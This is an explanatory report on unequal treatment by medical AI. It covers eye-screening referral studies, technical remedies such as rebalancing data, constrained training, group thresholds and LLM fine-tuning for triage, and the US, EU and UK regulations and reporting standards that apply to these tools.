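Johns Hopkins researchers studied this next step in *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (2026). The study included 3,745 adults who came to the Johns Hopkins eye institute, 393 after an AI exam and 3,352 after a primary care doctor's referral, according to the Johns Hopkins Medicine press release *AI-Assisted Diagnostic Tool Shown to Reduce Eye Care Disparities* (2026). Black patients probably made up 64.9% of the first group and 44.4% of the second. The press release describes these figures as the percentages of Black patients who got a referral with and without the AI tool, but everyone in the study had a referral.

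Part of that difference may arise because the clinics with AI served more Black patients. After the researchers adjusted for social and medical differences, patients who came through the AI route were still 15% more likely to be Black. The team's leader, Alvin Liu, thinks an immediate result convinces people that they need care. The researchers call the analysis exploratory, and it did not measure whether anyone's sight improved. A director of the company that makes the AI system co-authored this study, the earlier Johns Hopkins study and the trial with young people.

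A trial in Rwanda supports Liu's explanation. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports that researchers randomly divided 275 patients who needed a referral into two groups. One group got an AI result immediately, and the other got advice from a human grader later. In the AI group, 51.5% went to the referral appointment, compared with 39.6% in the other group. Men were more likely to go than women, so faster results alone may not give both sexes equal access to treatment.

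*Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* pooled six studies and found that patients were 1.89 times as likely to take up a referral after AI screening as after standard care (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03). The results varied widely between studies, and four of the six also included other measures to encourage patients to attend. The pooled result doesn't show which patients gained most.

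Access also depends on which clinics can afford the equipment. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* tested a version of the system that works with a cheaper, handheld camera, and found no bias by race, ethnicity or sex in its accuracy among 626 participants. This gives reason to expect the system to work for different patients, but it doesn't show that poorer clinics will buy it.

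A larger randomised trial, AI-BRIDGE, may show whether AI screening narrows racial gaps in follow-up care. According to a registry entry reproduced by Syfrah, it is planned to run in nine clinics from August 2026 to 2030. Its main outcome is the share of patients of each race and ethnicity who get the recommended eye care within six months.

### A model that explains more of Black patients' knee pain

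Black patients with knee osteoarthritis report more pain on average than white patients whose X-rays radiologists grade as equally severe. One possible reason is that the standard grades miss some of the damage that causes pain. To look for that damage, in 2021 Pierson and colleagues trained a neural network to predict each patient's reported pain from X-rays, instead of only copying the radiologists' grades. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* says they trained the model on X-rays from 2,877 people and tested it on 1,295 others.

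The model predicted pain 61% better than traditional measures and accounted for about five times as much of the racial difference in pain, according to *Assessing Pain Research*. If Black patients' pain scores were 10 points worse on average and the standard grades accounted for one of those points, the model would account for about five. The remaining five could come from causes outside the knee or from damage that the model also misses.

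*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* presents the model as unusual because its developers built it to remedy a disparity. Maurud, Henni and Moen (2023), in *Health Equity in Clinical Research Informatics*, also count it among the few projects that use AI to address existing inequities instead of only checking AI for bias.

The researchers tested the model on stored X-rays, and there appears to be no published report of doctors using it to treat patients. Its benefit is therefore still hypothetical. Doctors can already ask patients how much their knees hurt, so the model would help mainly where a decision, such as whether to operate, depends on how bad the X-ray looks. Even then, a trial would have to show that the additional operations relieved pain.

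## Which technical remedies reduce unequal treatment, and at what cost?

Developers can try to reduce unequal treatment by changing a model's training data, its training method or its output. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) covers 467 studies, of which 267 tried to reduce a bias. Most of these (176) changed the training method, while 96 changed the data and 31 adjusted the output of a finished model, with some studies combining approaches. However, the problem often starts before training, in the data or the choice of target.

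### Collecting and rebalancing data

If a model makes more errors for a group because its training data included few members of that group, the obvious remedy is to collect more data from them. But recruiting patients takes time and money, so developers often rebalance the data they have. They can repeat existing records, give them more weight, or create artificial ones. A common method called SMOTE creates an artificial record with values between those of two similar real patients. For example, it might use the records of a woman of 60 with a creatinine level of 1.0 and a woman of 64 with a level of 1.4 to create a record for a woman of 62 with a level of 1.2.

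Straw, Rees and Nachev (2024), in *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction*, tried this and other remedies on published heart disease models. Of the 60 papers they reviewed in full, only three mentioned that a model performed differently for women and men. They rebuilt models from two public datasets, one for predicting deaths among 299 people with heart failure and the other for detecting coronary artery disease, a narrowing of the heart's arteries. The rebuilt models matched the published accuracy (84% and 86%) but missed deaths and disease more often in women than in men. The table shows average false negative rates over 100 runs.

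| Training data | Heart failure, women | Heart failure, men | Coronary disease, women | Coronary disease, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.0% | 28.5% | 24.9% | 13.2% |
| Balanced with artificial women | 85.3% | 67.4% | 4.8% | 12.5% |
| Women only | 74.0% | 66.6% | 4.0% | 23.0% |
| Men only | 78.7% | 64.7% | 22.3% | 12.2% |

Balancing the coronary data seemed to make the model much better for women without making it worse for men. Balancing the heart failure data made the model much worse for both sexes. Straw and colleagues suggest that the signs of disease differ between women and men, so training a model on both together may make it less accurate. They also point out that artificial patients add no new information. But this doesn't fully explain the heart failure results, because the model trained only on men also missed far more of the men's deaths than the original model did.

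Another problem is that the figures for women are inconsistent. Of the 105 real women with heart failure, 32% died. A model that missed 85% of those deaths would be wrong about at least 28% of the women, so its accuracy for women couldn't exceed 72%, but the paper reports 78%. The most likely explanation is that the test data also contained artificial women, who had a lower death rate. If the same happened with the coronary data, part of the fall from 24.9% to 4.8% may be an improvement only for artificial patients. The original gap is also uncertain, because each heart failure test included only about ten women who died.

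### Changing the target

When a model predicts the wrong thing, the remedy is to train it on a better target, since rebalancing doesn't help. Obermeyer and colleagues trained a model on an index of health and cost, which reduced the racial gap in illness by 84%.

The main difficulty is finding a better target that hospitals already record. The replacement can also be biased. For example, a count of diagnosed illnesses leaves out the illnesses of people who rarely see a doctor.

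### Constraining the training

A model normally learns by reducing its prediction errors. Developers can add a penalty for treating groups differently:

*training loss = prediction error + λ × gap between groups*

The number λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for a smaller gap. In a variant called adversarial training, a second model is trained to predict the patient's sex, race or age from the first model's internal features. The first model receives a penalty whenever the prediction is correct, so it learns to discard that information. These methods suit models that use group membership as a shortcut, such as classifying patients as healthy because they are young rather than because the data show no signs of disease.

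Straw and colleagues tested an adversarial method on the heart data. For coronary disease, it reduced the gap in false negative rates from 28 to 19 percentage points, but accuracy fell from 86.3% to 82.9%. For heart failure, it reduced the gap only from 21 to 20 points.

Larger experiments with X-rays had better results, at least on the main measure. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports on 3,456 models trained on the Boston chest X-rays using six methods. The rate at which an ordinary model missed an enlarged heart differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Some constrained models closed this gap and had a similar AUC.

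However, the AUC does not reflect some drawbacks. Among the models Yang and colleagues examined for labelling X-rays "no finding", those with smaller gaps in error rates had larger gaps in calibration and, on average, lower precision (the share of positive results that are right). In an earlier study, *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) compared nine methods and found that those that equalised results between groups did so by making them worse for every group.

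### Setting thresholds by group

Developers can also leave a finished model unchanged and adjust the score threshold for action for one group. This suits a model that ranks patients well but underestimates one group's risk. Suppose women with a score of 7% have a true risk of 10%, and men's scores are accurate. If a clinic refers women with scores of at least 7% and men with scores of at least 10%, it uses the same true-risk threshold for both.

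If the scores were already accurate for both sexes, the same two thresholds would have the opposite effect. The clinic would refer a woman with a risk of 8% and turn away a man with the same risk. Developers therefore need to check calibration before they choose thresholds. In the scoping review, only 14 of the 435 studies that compared groups considered calibration.

In the Scottish troponin trial, the lower threshold for women identified heart damage in up to 901 more of them, but women's outcomes did not clearly improve. Group thresholds also require knowing the patient's group when the decision is made, which is a problem when recorded sex is misleading.

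### Levelling down and levelling up

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) explains why attempts to equalise error rates often harm the better-served group. Developers usually look for the most accurate model with equal error rates. They lose the least accuracy by changing the decisions the model is least sure about, in both groups. This moves some uncertain cases to "high risk" in the worse-served group and to "low risk" in the better-served group.

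Suppose that a system screens 1,000 Black and 1,000 white patients for future lung cancer, and that 100 people in each group will develop it.

| | Cancers missed, Black | Cancers missed, white | False alarms, Black | False alarms, white | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 40 | 20 | 90 | 90 | 240 |
| Meeting in the middle | 30 | 30 | 130 | 50 | 240 |
| Helping Black patients partway | 30 | 20 | 130 | 90 | 270 |
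| Levelling up | 20 | 20 | 200 | 90 | 330 |

Meeting in the middle closes the gap without adding any errors, but the system still misses 60 cancers. Ten more white patients have a missed cancer, and those extra misses do nothing for Black patients, who would gain just as much from a lower threshold for them alone. White patients also get 40 fewer false alarms, but they are almost certainly worse off overall, because a missed lung cancer is almost certainly worse than four false alarms.

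Levelling up finds 20 more cancers than the original system but also produces 110 more false alarms among Black patients. Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend it for medicine. They would set a minimum standard for every group, such as finding at least 80% of cancers, instead of requiring equal rates, mainly because an accurate diagnosis is good in itself and usually takes nothing away from anyone else. For example, missing a man's cancer does not help a woman with the same disease.

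That argument is weaker when care is scarce. In the example, the original system flags 320 patients and levelling up flags 450. If the hospital can scan only 320, it can't level up. Meeting in the middle also flags 320, so the scans that white patients lose would go to Black patients, and the hospital would have to decide whether that is fair. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept levelling down in some cases where one group has an unjustified advantage in access to something scarce. They also accept it as a temporary tactic, such as making a model unsellable until its developer improves it for the worse-served group.

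Levelling down is easy to overlook because developers often report only the gap between groups. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran tutorial examples from two popular fairness toolkits and found that both narrowed the gap partly by worsening results for the better-served group. The examples used non-medical data, but the same check is possible for any medical model if developers publish each group's error rates before and after the change.

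### Building separate models

Separate models are suitable when a disease presents differently in each group and both groups are large. In the coronary data, the model trained on women missed 4.0% of cases in women, compared with 24.9% for the original shared model. The model trained on men missed 12.2% of cases in men, compared with 13.2%. In the smaller heart failure dataset, separate models did much worse than the shared one. The women's training data included artificial patients in both datasets, so the size of the gain for women is doubtful here too.

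The main drawback of separate models is that each one learns from fewer people, which was probably the problem with the models by race that Khor and colleagues tested. Separate models for women and men also leave it unclear which one a doctor should use for an intersex patient or a transgender patient who takes hormones.

### Fine-tuning a language model

Fine-tuning means continuing a language model's training on examples of a particular task. It is suited to a model whose answers change with details that shouldn't matter. Other remedies need no training. They include the blinding and fairness instructions that had mixed results for Young and Matthews, and the team whose members see different versions of a patient.

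In an audit of children's triage, Aljohani and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 117,000 cases labelled with nurses' urgency ratings. They tested it and nine other models on 352 real cases, adding one phrase at a time about the child's race, language, insurance, housing or other circumstances. They dropped one model because it rarely gave the same answer twice. Fine-tuning cut the share of changed decisions from 16.02% to 5.27%. The table shows how often the nine remaining models changed their answer when the phrase stated race or language.

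| Model | Kind | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | Small, trained for triage | 4.6% |
| MedLLaMA2-7B | Small, medical | 10.5% |
| MedGemma-4B | Small, medical | 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Small, general | 19.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Medium, general | 22.8% |
| MedGemma-27B | Medium, medical | 40.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Large, general | 52.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medium, general | 57.7% |
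| MedGemma-27B, text version | Medium, medical | 71.7% |

Larger models were not more consistent, and medical training did not guarantee consistency either. The two small medical models did fairly well, but the two medium-sized ones did badly.

A model can change its answers when a patient's race is stated without treating racial groups very differently. Before fine-tuning, Qwen changed 19.0% of its answers when the text said the child was Black and 15.9% when it said the child was white. In both cases, slightly more answers became less urgent than became more urgent, with a difference of 2.0 percentage points for Black children and 1.7 for white children. The model was reacting mostly to the extra line of text, so fine-tuning had little racial gap to remove.

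Fine-tuning had a more important effect on language, almost eliminating the difference between families who needed an interpreter and those who spoke English. When the text described the family as needing an interpreter, the original model raised the urgency of 17.1% of cases and lowered it for 8.8%. When the text described the family as English-speaking, it raised the urgency of 4.8% and lowered it for 14.2%. After fine-tuning, the figures were 1.7% and 3.7% for families who needed an interpreter, and 1.7% and 4.5% for those who spoke English.

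A model could also achieve this by ignoring everything added to a case. Aljohani and colleagues ruled that out by adding serious symptoms. When the child was having a seizure, the fine-tuned model raised the urgency in every case, while the original model raised it in 85.8%. For severe pain, the fine-tuned model raised it in 89.8% of cases and the original in 63.9%.

The fine-tuned model still rated 10.5% of cases as less urgent when the text mentioned a busy night or weekend, although crowding doesn't change how ill a child is. The model may also have learned the nurses' biases. A second test used 245 handbook cases, but the training data included the same number of handbook-style cases, so this test may not have been independent. The audit did not vary the child's sex, so it provides no evidence that fine-tuning would reduce the gap between women and men in chest pain.

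### When a model moves to another hospital

Yang and colleagues also tested their Boston models on X-rays from other American hospitals, Spain and Vietnam. The most accurate models in Boston were usually the most accurate elsewhere, but the fairest often were not. In 5 of 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic, the models with smaller gaps in Boston had larger gaps elsewhere. In another 3, the gaps in Boston were only weakly related to those elsewhere.

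In one example, a model trained at Stanford wrongly labelled ill women and ill men as healthy at almost the same rate there. On the Boston X-rays, this error rose by 3.9 percentage points for women but only 0.8 for men, leaving women worse off. The model was unchanged, so the difference came from the new images or patients, and a test at Stanford could not have revealed it.

Yang and colleagues looked for a way to choose a model that would stay fair at other hospitals. The best method was to choose the model whose internal features contained the least information about the patient's age, sex or race, rather than the one with the smallest gap in Boston. Across 42 combinations of hospital data, diagnosis and patient characteristic, models chosen this way had smaller gaps on average. *Toward Robust Medical Fairness* (2025), which proposes a new training method, still describes fairness across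 hospitals as an open challenge, partly because equipment and scanning procedures differ.

### Removing useful differences

If less demographic information is better, removing all of it might seem best. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, show why it isn't. If a model's features contain no trace of sex, the model must flag the same share of women and men. Suppose that 10% of men and 5% of women have a disease, and the model flags 8% of each. It then misses at least 2 in 100 men, and it wrongly flags at least 3 in 100 women. Whatever share it flags, the two error rates add up to at least 5%, the difference in how common the disease is:

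*error rate in women + error rate in men ≥ |share of women who are ill − share of men who are ill|*

Parikh and colleagues tested this on Stanford X-rays, after removing half of the ill women from the data to make the disease rarer in women. For fluid in the lungs, removing most of the information about sex lowered the AUC only from 0.84 to 0.83 and halved the gap in error rates between the sexes, from 10 to 5 percentage points. But the gap in how often a positive result was correct doubled, from 8 to 16 points, which would have given doctors more reason to doubt a positive result for one sex than for the other.

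The X-ray results are milder than the paper's argument suggests, since one gap shrank while another grew. The clearest damage occurred in non-medical data, such as Dutch census data, where the gap in error rates rose from 5 to 31 points. None of the methods removed all the information about sex or race. Parikh and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found benefits because those studies' methods also left some of it in place. If they are right, their results are compatible with those of Yang and colleagues, and developers should remove the excess information but keep what the diagnosis needs.

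One way to do this is to make the features similar between the sexes only among patients with the same diagnosis. The model then represents ill women like ill men and healthy women like healthy men, but it can still flag more men if more men are ill. On the lung X-rays, this reduced the gap in error rates to 2 points with the same AUC of 0.83. The method should also still work if the model is moved to a hospital where the disease is more common in one sex, as long as nothing else differs. But it can hide differences in severity. If women with the disease tend to be sicker than men with it, the model has to treat a severe case in a woman like a milder one in a man.

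### Matching the remedy to the difference

*A translational perspective towards clinical AI fairness* argues that medical AI should aim for equity instead of equality, because some differences between groups have clinical reasons. A developer therefore needs to know how a difference affects patients and what causes it before trying to remove it.

| Difference | Effect | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
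| A score ranks Black patients too low because it predicts cost | Harmful | Change the target |
| A model misses more disease in the sex that is rare in its training data | Harmful | Collect data from more real patients of that sex |
| A score underestimates women's risk | Harmful | Recalibrate it, or set a separate threshold |
| A triage model reacts to the family's language | Harmful if it delays a sicker child | Fine-tune the model, or remove the detail |
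| A system follows the label and starts women on less zolpidem | Probably beneficial | Keep the difference and monitor the results |
| Men get an extra half point that never changes a referral | Neutral | Leave it, but check again if the threshold changes |

Some harmful differences have no technical remedy. Straw and colleagues note that a disease may be harder to predict in one sex from the available measurements. In that case, a hospital can change the care it provides alongside the model. In their scoping review, Liu and colleagues suggest offering an extra test or an earlier appointment with a clinician to patients whose illness a model tends to miss.

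### Little-studied patients and fields of medicine

The evidence on all these remedies comes from a narrow part of medicine. Of the 467 studies in the scoping review, 56% examined race or ethnicity, 52% sex or gender, and 30% age. Few considered how these characteristics combine, and sexual orientation and religion each appeared in one study. Many authors used "sex" and "gender" interchangeably, so Liu and colleagues had to count them together.

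Nine fields had fewer than five studies each, including family medicine, anaesthesiology, rheumatology and oral health. An earlier review had found about 200 studies of AI in oral health, but Liu and colleagues found only one on its fairness. The gap in family medicine is particularly important because family doctors often decide who sees a specialist.

Two-thirds of the 467 studies used only public datasets, and just 33 involved clinicians in developing or testing a system. The search ended in September 2024, so newer work may have filled some of these gaps. All the studies relied on data collected in the past, which can show that a remedy changes a model's errors but not that it makes patients healthier.

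## What do laws, regulators and reporting standards require?

Developers and hospitals are largely free to decide whether to use these remedies. Rules in the United States and the European Union require them to look for unequal treatment, but hardly any set a limit on how unequal a system's results may be. Since 2025, the US government has narrowed its civil rights rules, and the EU has postponed the relevant duties to 2027 and 2028. The US will also end its main disclosure requirement on 28 December 2026.

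### The American rule on decision tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health reform law, bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. It therefore applies to almost all hospitals, most doctors and many insurers, but not to companies that only sell them software.

In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule that applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools". According to the law firm McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*, the term covers any tool, automated or not, that supports clinical decisions. It includes both a language model that does triage and a paper chart for estimating kidney function. It excludes tools for scheduling, staffing and medical coding. Only the general ban applies, for example, if a program double-books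 patients who are likely to miss appointments and one racial group waits longer as a result.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* prohibits healthcare providers from discriminating through their use of these tools. It also requires them to make "reasonable efforts" both to identify tools whose inputs measure race, sex or another protected characteristic and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using each one. The ban took effect in July 2024 and the other two duties in May 2025.

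What counts as reasonable depends on the provider. In its commentary on the rule, HHS said it would consider a provider's size and resources, whether it used the tool as the developer intended, what the developer had disclosed about possible discrimination, and whether the provider had a procedure for evaluating tools. A university hospital must therefore do more than a village practice. McDermott suggests checklists, written policies and staff training, and warns that providers are responsible for how they use a tool regardless of the developer's liability. This can be hard on providers, because they may not know what data the developer used. HHS acknowledged this problem, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*.

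The rule doesn't ban race or sex as an input. HHS said that race may attract more scrutiny than age, which more often has an evidence-based clinical purpose. A hospital can keep a lower troponin threshold for women if it can justify the difference medically. It can drop race from its equations, as many professional bodies have done. It can also keep a model that uses race if removing race would cause more disease to be missed.

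The duty to identify tools by their inputs is a poor way to find the harmful ones. Nearly every risk score uses age or sex, so a hospital will list many harmless tools. The score that predicted cost instead of illness would be listed only because it used age and sex, and its inputs would give no one a reason to check its effect on Black patients. The X-ray networks that missed more disease in some groups received only images, so they might not be listed.

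### Weaker enforcement since 2025

On 22 October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the 2024 rule that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that HHS can't enforce those parts and that the rest of the rule remains in force. The section on decision tools still applies, but if a tool gives transgender patients worse results because of their gender identity, HHS can probably no longer treat this as sex discrimination under the rule.

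A second change concerns race. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. According to LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of care for older people, the HHS regulations used to cover practices with a discriminatory effect (disparate impact) as well as intentional discrimination. On 23 July 2026 HHS ended liability for discriminatory effects without intent, effective immediately. The Department of Justice (2025) had made the same change to its own regulations the previous December.

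HHS argued that the law itself prohibits only intentional discrimination, and that the old regulations encouraged organisations to balance their numbers by race to avoid investigation. That concern is fair if a hospital responds to a racial gap by changing decisions until the totals match, regardless of who is ill. But developers of medical AI rarely intend to discriminate. Nobody designed the cost score to disadvantage Black patients, so a rule against only intentional discrimination would probably not cover it. Patients can't easily challenge such tools themselves, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals can't sue over disparate impact under Title VI.

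HHS will still treat statistical disparities as evidence of intent. A hospital that found a racial gap and did nothing could therefore face more legal risk than one that never checked, which discourages checking. The July change kept the Section 1557 duties to identify tools and reduce risks, which counteract this incentive. It is unclear how HHS will enforce those duties when a tool unintentionally harms one racial group.

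### A label that hospitals are about to lose

Since January 2025, a federal rule known as HTI-1 has required developers to explain how their predictive tools work if the tools are supplied with certified health-record software. HHS (2023) said that this information would let users assess algorithms for fairness, validity and safety, and that certified software supports care at more than 96% of hospitals.

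The label, or "model card", has 31 items. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists among them the tool's output, its intended use, its training and test data, and whether it uses specific demographic data or information about social circumstances. Developers also had to describe how they had tried to make the output fair. For the cost score, the output and intended use would have been the most useful items. A hospital committee could have seen the problem without any statistics by reading that the output was "predicted cost" and the use was "finding patients who need extra care".

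On 28 October 2026, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of HHS that certifies this software, published a final rule, HTI-5, that abolishes the label. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) gives an effective date 60 days after publication, so the label is still mandatory in early December. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that HTI-5 also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools.

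ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the model cards, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule are the right places to deal with the safety of algorithms. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports estimated savings of $1.55 billion, but that figure covers the whole rule, which removes 14 of 60 certification criteria, so it doesn't show what the model cards cost.

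A large majority of commenters on the proposal opposed removing the label. Some pointed out that its main readers were the hospital staff who choose and monitor software, not doctors at the bedside. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the label to the nutrition information on food, which few shoppers read every time but which is there for those who need it.

ONC's reliance on the nondiscrimination rule is also partly circular. A hospital's duties under that rule depend partly on what the developer has told it, and after 28 December HTI-1 will no longer require the developer to tell it anything. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 items into their purchase contracts. A large hospital system can insist on that, but a rural clinic may have to accept the seller's terms.

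In January, Holland & Knight (2026) reported that the original proposal would also drop gender identity, pronouns and a "sex parameter for clinical use" from the patient details that certified software must be able to record. The sex parameter indicates which sex-specific reference range suits a particular patient, which software needs to know to interpret a transgender man's kidney and troponin tests. The final rule's table of contents lists no change to patient demographics, so the rule seems to keep these fields.

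### What the FDA expects

The FDA reviews AI systems that count as medical devices, such as classifiers for X-rays. In draft guidance from January 2025, it recommended that developers test their systems on data that represent the intended patients and report performance by subgroup, including sex, age, race and ethnicity. FDA guidance isn't binding, even when final, but a company that departs from it has to persuade the agency that its evidence is good enough.

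The draft doesn't set a maximum gap between groups, so it allows a system to be less accurate for women because the disease is harder to detect in them, provided the developer reports the gap. But it also allows a reported gap that the developer could have fixed.

In the same month, the FDA proposed stricter tests for pulse oximeters, which tend to overestimate blood oxygen in people with darker skin. Manufacturers would test a device on at least 150 people with a range of measured skin tones. The 2013 guidance recommended at least ten people, of whom two or 15%, whichever was more, should have dark skin. Measured skin tone is a better basis for these tests than recorded race.

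Many tools never go through FDA review. A 2016 law exempts software that gives clinicians recommendations, as long as it doesn't analyse images or signals and clinicians can review the basis for its advice. The FDA reviews a neural network that reads chest X-rays, but a heart-risk calculator built into a patient's record can be exempt. In January 2026 the agency relaxed its interpretation of the exemption. For many exempt tools, Section 1557 will be the main federal safeguard once the label disappears.

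### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act puts most of the duties on developers. Its strictest requirements are for "high-risk" systems, which include emergency patient triage and most AI that needs outside approval as a medical device. Their training and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative of the intended patients and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also state what the data are supposed to measure, which might help someone notice when the data measure something else, such as the cost of care instead of illness.

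Developers must then check the data for biases that are likely to harm health or safety, affect fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures against them. This requirement comes closer than the American label to separating harmful differences from others. If separate models for women and men make a risk score more accurate for both, the difference between the models isn't a bias that the developer has to remove. But the Act doesn't define how much harm is too much, so developers and the bodies that inspect them will need technical standards to decide.

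None of these duties applies yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin (2026). According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the law postpones the rules for systems on the Act's own list of high-risk uses, such as triage, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The law also postpones the rules for AI in products covered by other safety laws, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The amendments also allow the EU to stop applying duties that duplicate another safety law. In December 2025 the European Commission separately proposed to regulate AI in medical devices mainly through medical-device law, which could change the requirements again.

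One part of the Omnibus makes it easier to find bias. To learn whether a model misses more disease in Black patients, a developer has to know which patients are Black, but EU privacy law restricts the use of data on racial or ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation. The original Act let developers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. According to Lewis Silkin, the new Article 4a extends this permission to developers and users of other AI systems, but only where strictly necessary.

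According to DLA Piper, a developer must meet all of the safeguards. One is that anonymised or artificial data would not be adequate. This will often be true in medicine, because artificial patients add no new information. The permission is less useful where the data don't exist. French law, for instance, tightly restricts the collection of ethnic statistics, so a developer there may be allowed to test for racial bias but have no records to use.

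### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has no general AI law. The medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, treats medical AI as a device, and the Equality Act 2010 applies to the care that results. Under the Act, a policy that does not mention sex or race but puts one sex or race at a disadvantage is unlawful unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. NHS bodies must also consider how their decisions affect equality, including decisions to buy software.

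In 2024 an independent review for the UK government warned of bias in pulse oximeters and AI devices, and called for better testing across the population. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to give non-binding advice on new rules for AI in healthcare.

### STANDING Together and what a dataset's label can tell a hospital

Where the law doesn't require disclosure, voluntary standards can help. STANDING Together, an international project, published 29 recommendations on health datasets in December 2024. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed, and 194 of them voted on the draft items over several rounds. The recommendations have two parts, one for people who compile datasets and one for people who use them to build or test AI.

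Dataset compilers should explain why and how they collected the data, which groups are included or missing, how they recorded characteristics such as sex and ethnicity, and any known biases. Developers should identify in advance which groups a system might harm, compare its performance in those groups and report what remains uncertain. The project describes these items as prompts for inquiry, not a checklist. It also argues that every dataset has limitations, so readers should be wary when none are reported.

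A hospital could learn from such documentation, for example, that women are a minority in the Indian liver data, that the "gender" column in the Boston emergency records holds a sex marker, and that software generated the labels in the large X-ray collections.

However, documentation can't show how a model behaves. For instance, the number of women in the liver data doesn't show how much more disease a model will miss in women than in men. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 guideline for publishing prediction models, partly fills this gap by recommending that researchers report a model's performance in important subgroups and explain what they did about fairness. Both standards are voluntary unless a journal, funder or buyer requires them.

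### How the rules would treat a harmful and a useful difference

Suppose all these rules applied to the score that predicted cost and to the GRACE 3.0 heart score, which has separate models for women and men.

| Rule | Cost score | GRACE 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1557, duty to identify tools | Hospital lists it because of age and sex, not race | Hospital lists it because of sex, and may keep it |
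| US label, until 28 December 2026 | Reveals that the output is cost | Reveals that it uses sex |
| FDA draft guidance | Results by race look equal if the developer checks them against cost | Results by sex show that women's deaths are harder to predict |
| EU AI Act, from 2027 or 2028 | Developer must examine whether cost measures need | Developer must check for harmful bias, and may keep the difference |
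| STANDING Together | Warns users if the compilers know that costs understate some groups' illness | Shows how many women the registries include and how they recorded sex |

The European duty and the American label, if people read it carefully, are the most likely to expose the problem with the cost score. A rule that only compares accuracy between groups could miss it. None of the rules would penalise GRACE 3.0 for treating women and men differently, and none requires evidence that using it improves their care.

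### Stricter duties or lighter ones?

The argument for stricter duties is that hospitals are responsible for AI tools but developers have the information about them. Few hospitals can test every tool they buy, and a patient can't tell that someone of another sex or race would have received different advice. Outside checks also reveal information that sellers don't publicise. *Nonalgorithmic* describes records from an American pilot in which AI companies help decide whether Medicare, the public insurance mainly for older people, will pay for a treatment. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinicians' review of the rest raised the approval rate to 84%. The companies earn part of their income from savings on denied care. These figures concern errors in general, not differences between groups, but a gap between women and men would be just as invisible without records.

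The opposing argument is that each duty costs money and can delay a tool that helps patients. Large companies can absorb the expense more easily than small ones, so ONC expects fewer requirements to increase competition. Yet Amazon, Google and Epic, a major supplier of hospital record software, also opposed the draft disclosure rule, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of such software, welcomed several changes in HTI-5.

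Badly designed requirements can also harm the patients they are meant to protect. If using sex as an input brings extra paperwork, a developer may leave it out and produce a score that underestimates women's risk. If a regulator demanded equal error rates, the easiest way to comply might be to make the tool less accurate for the group it serves better. And if eye clinics had to wait years for proof of equal performance in every small group, many patients would go without an exam that already works well for most.

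These objections are convincing against paperwork triggered by a tool's inputs and against fixed demands for equality. They are weaker against a duty to publish each group's missed cases and false alarms, with confidence intervals, since a developer that has tested its system properly already has most of those figures. That duty would still need to include checks at each hospital, because a model that is fair in one hospital can be unfair in another, and because tests of a single model don't show how it behaves when combined with other models. Small hospitals would need help from regulators, larger hospitals or developers.
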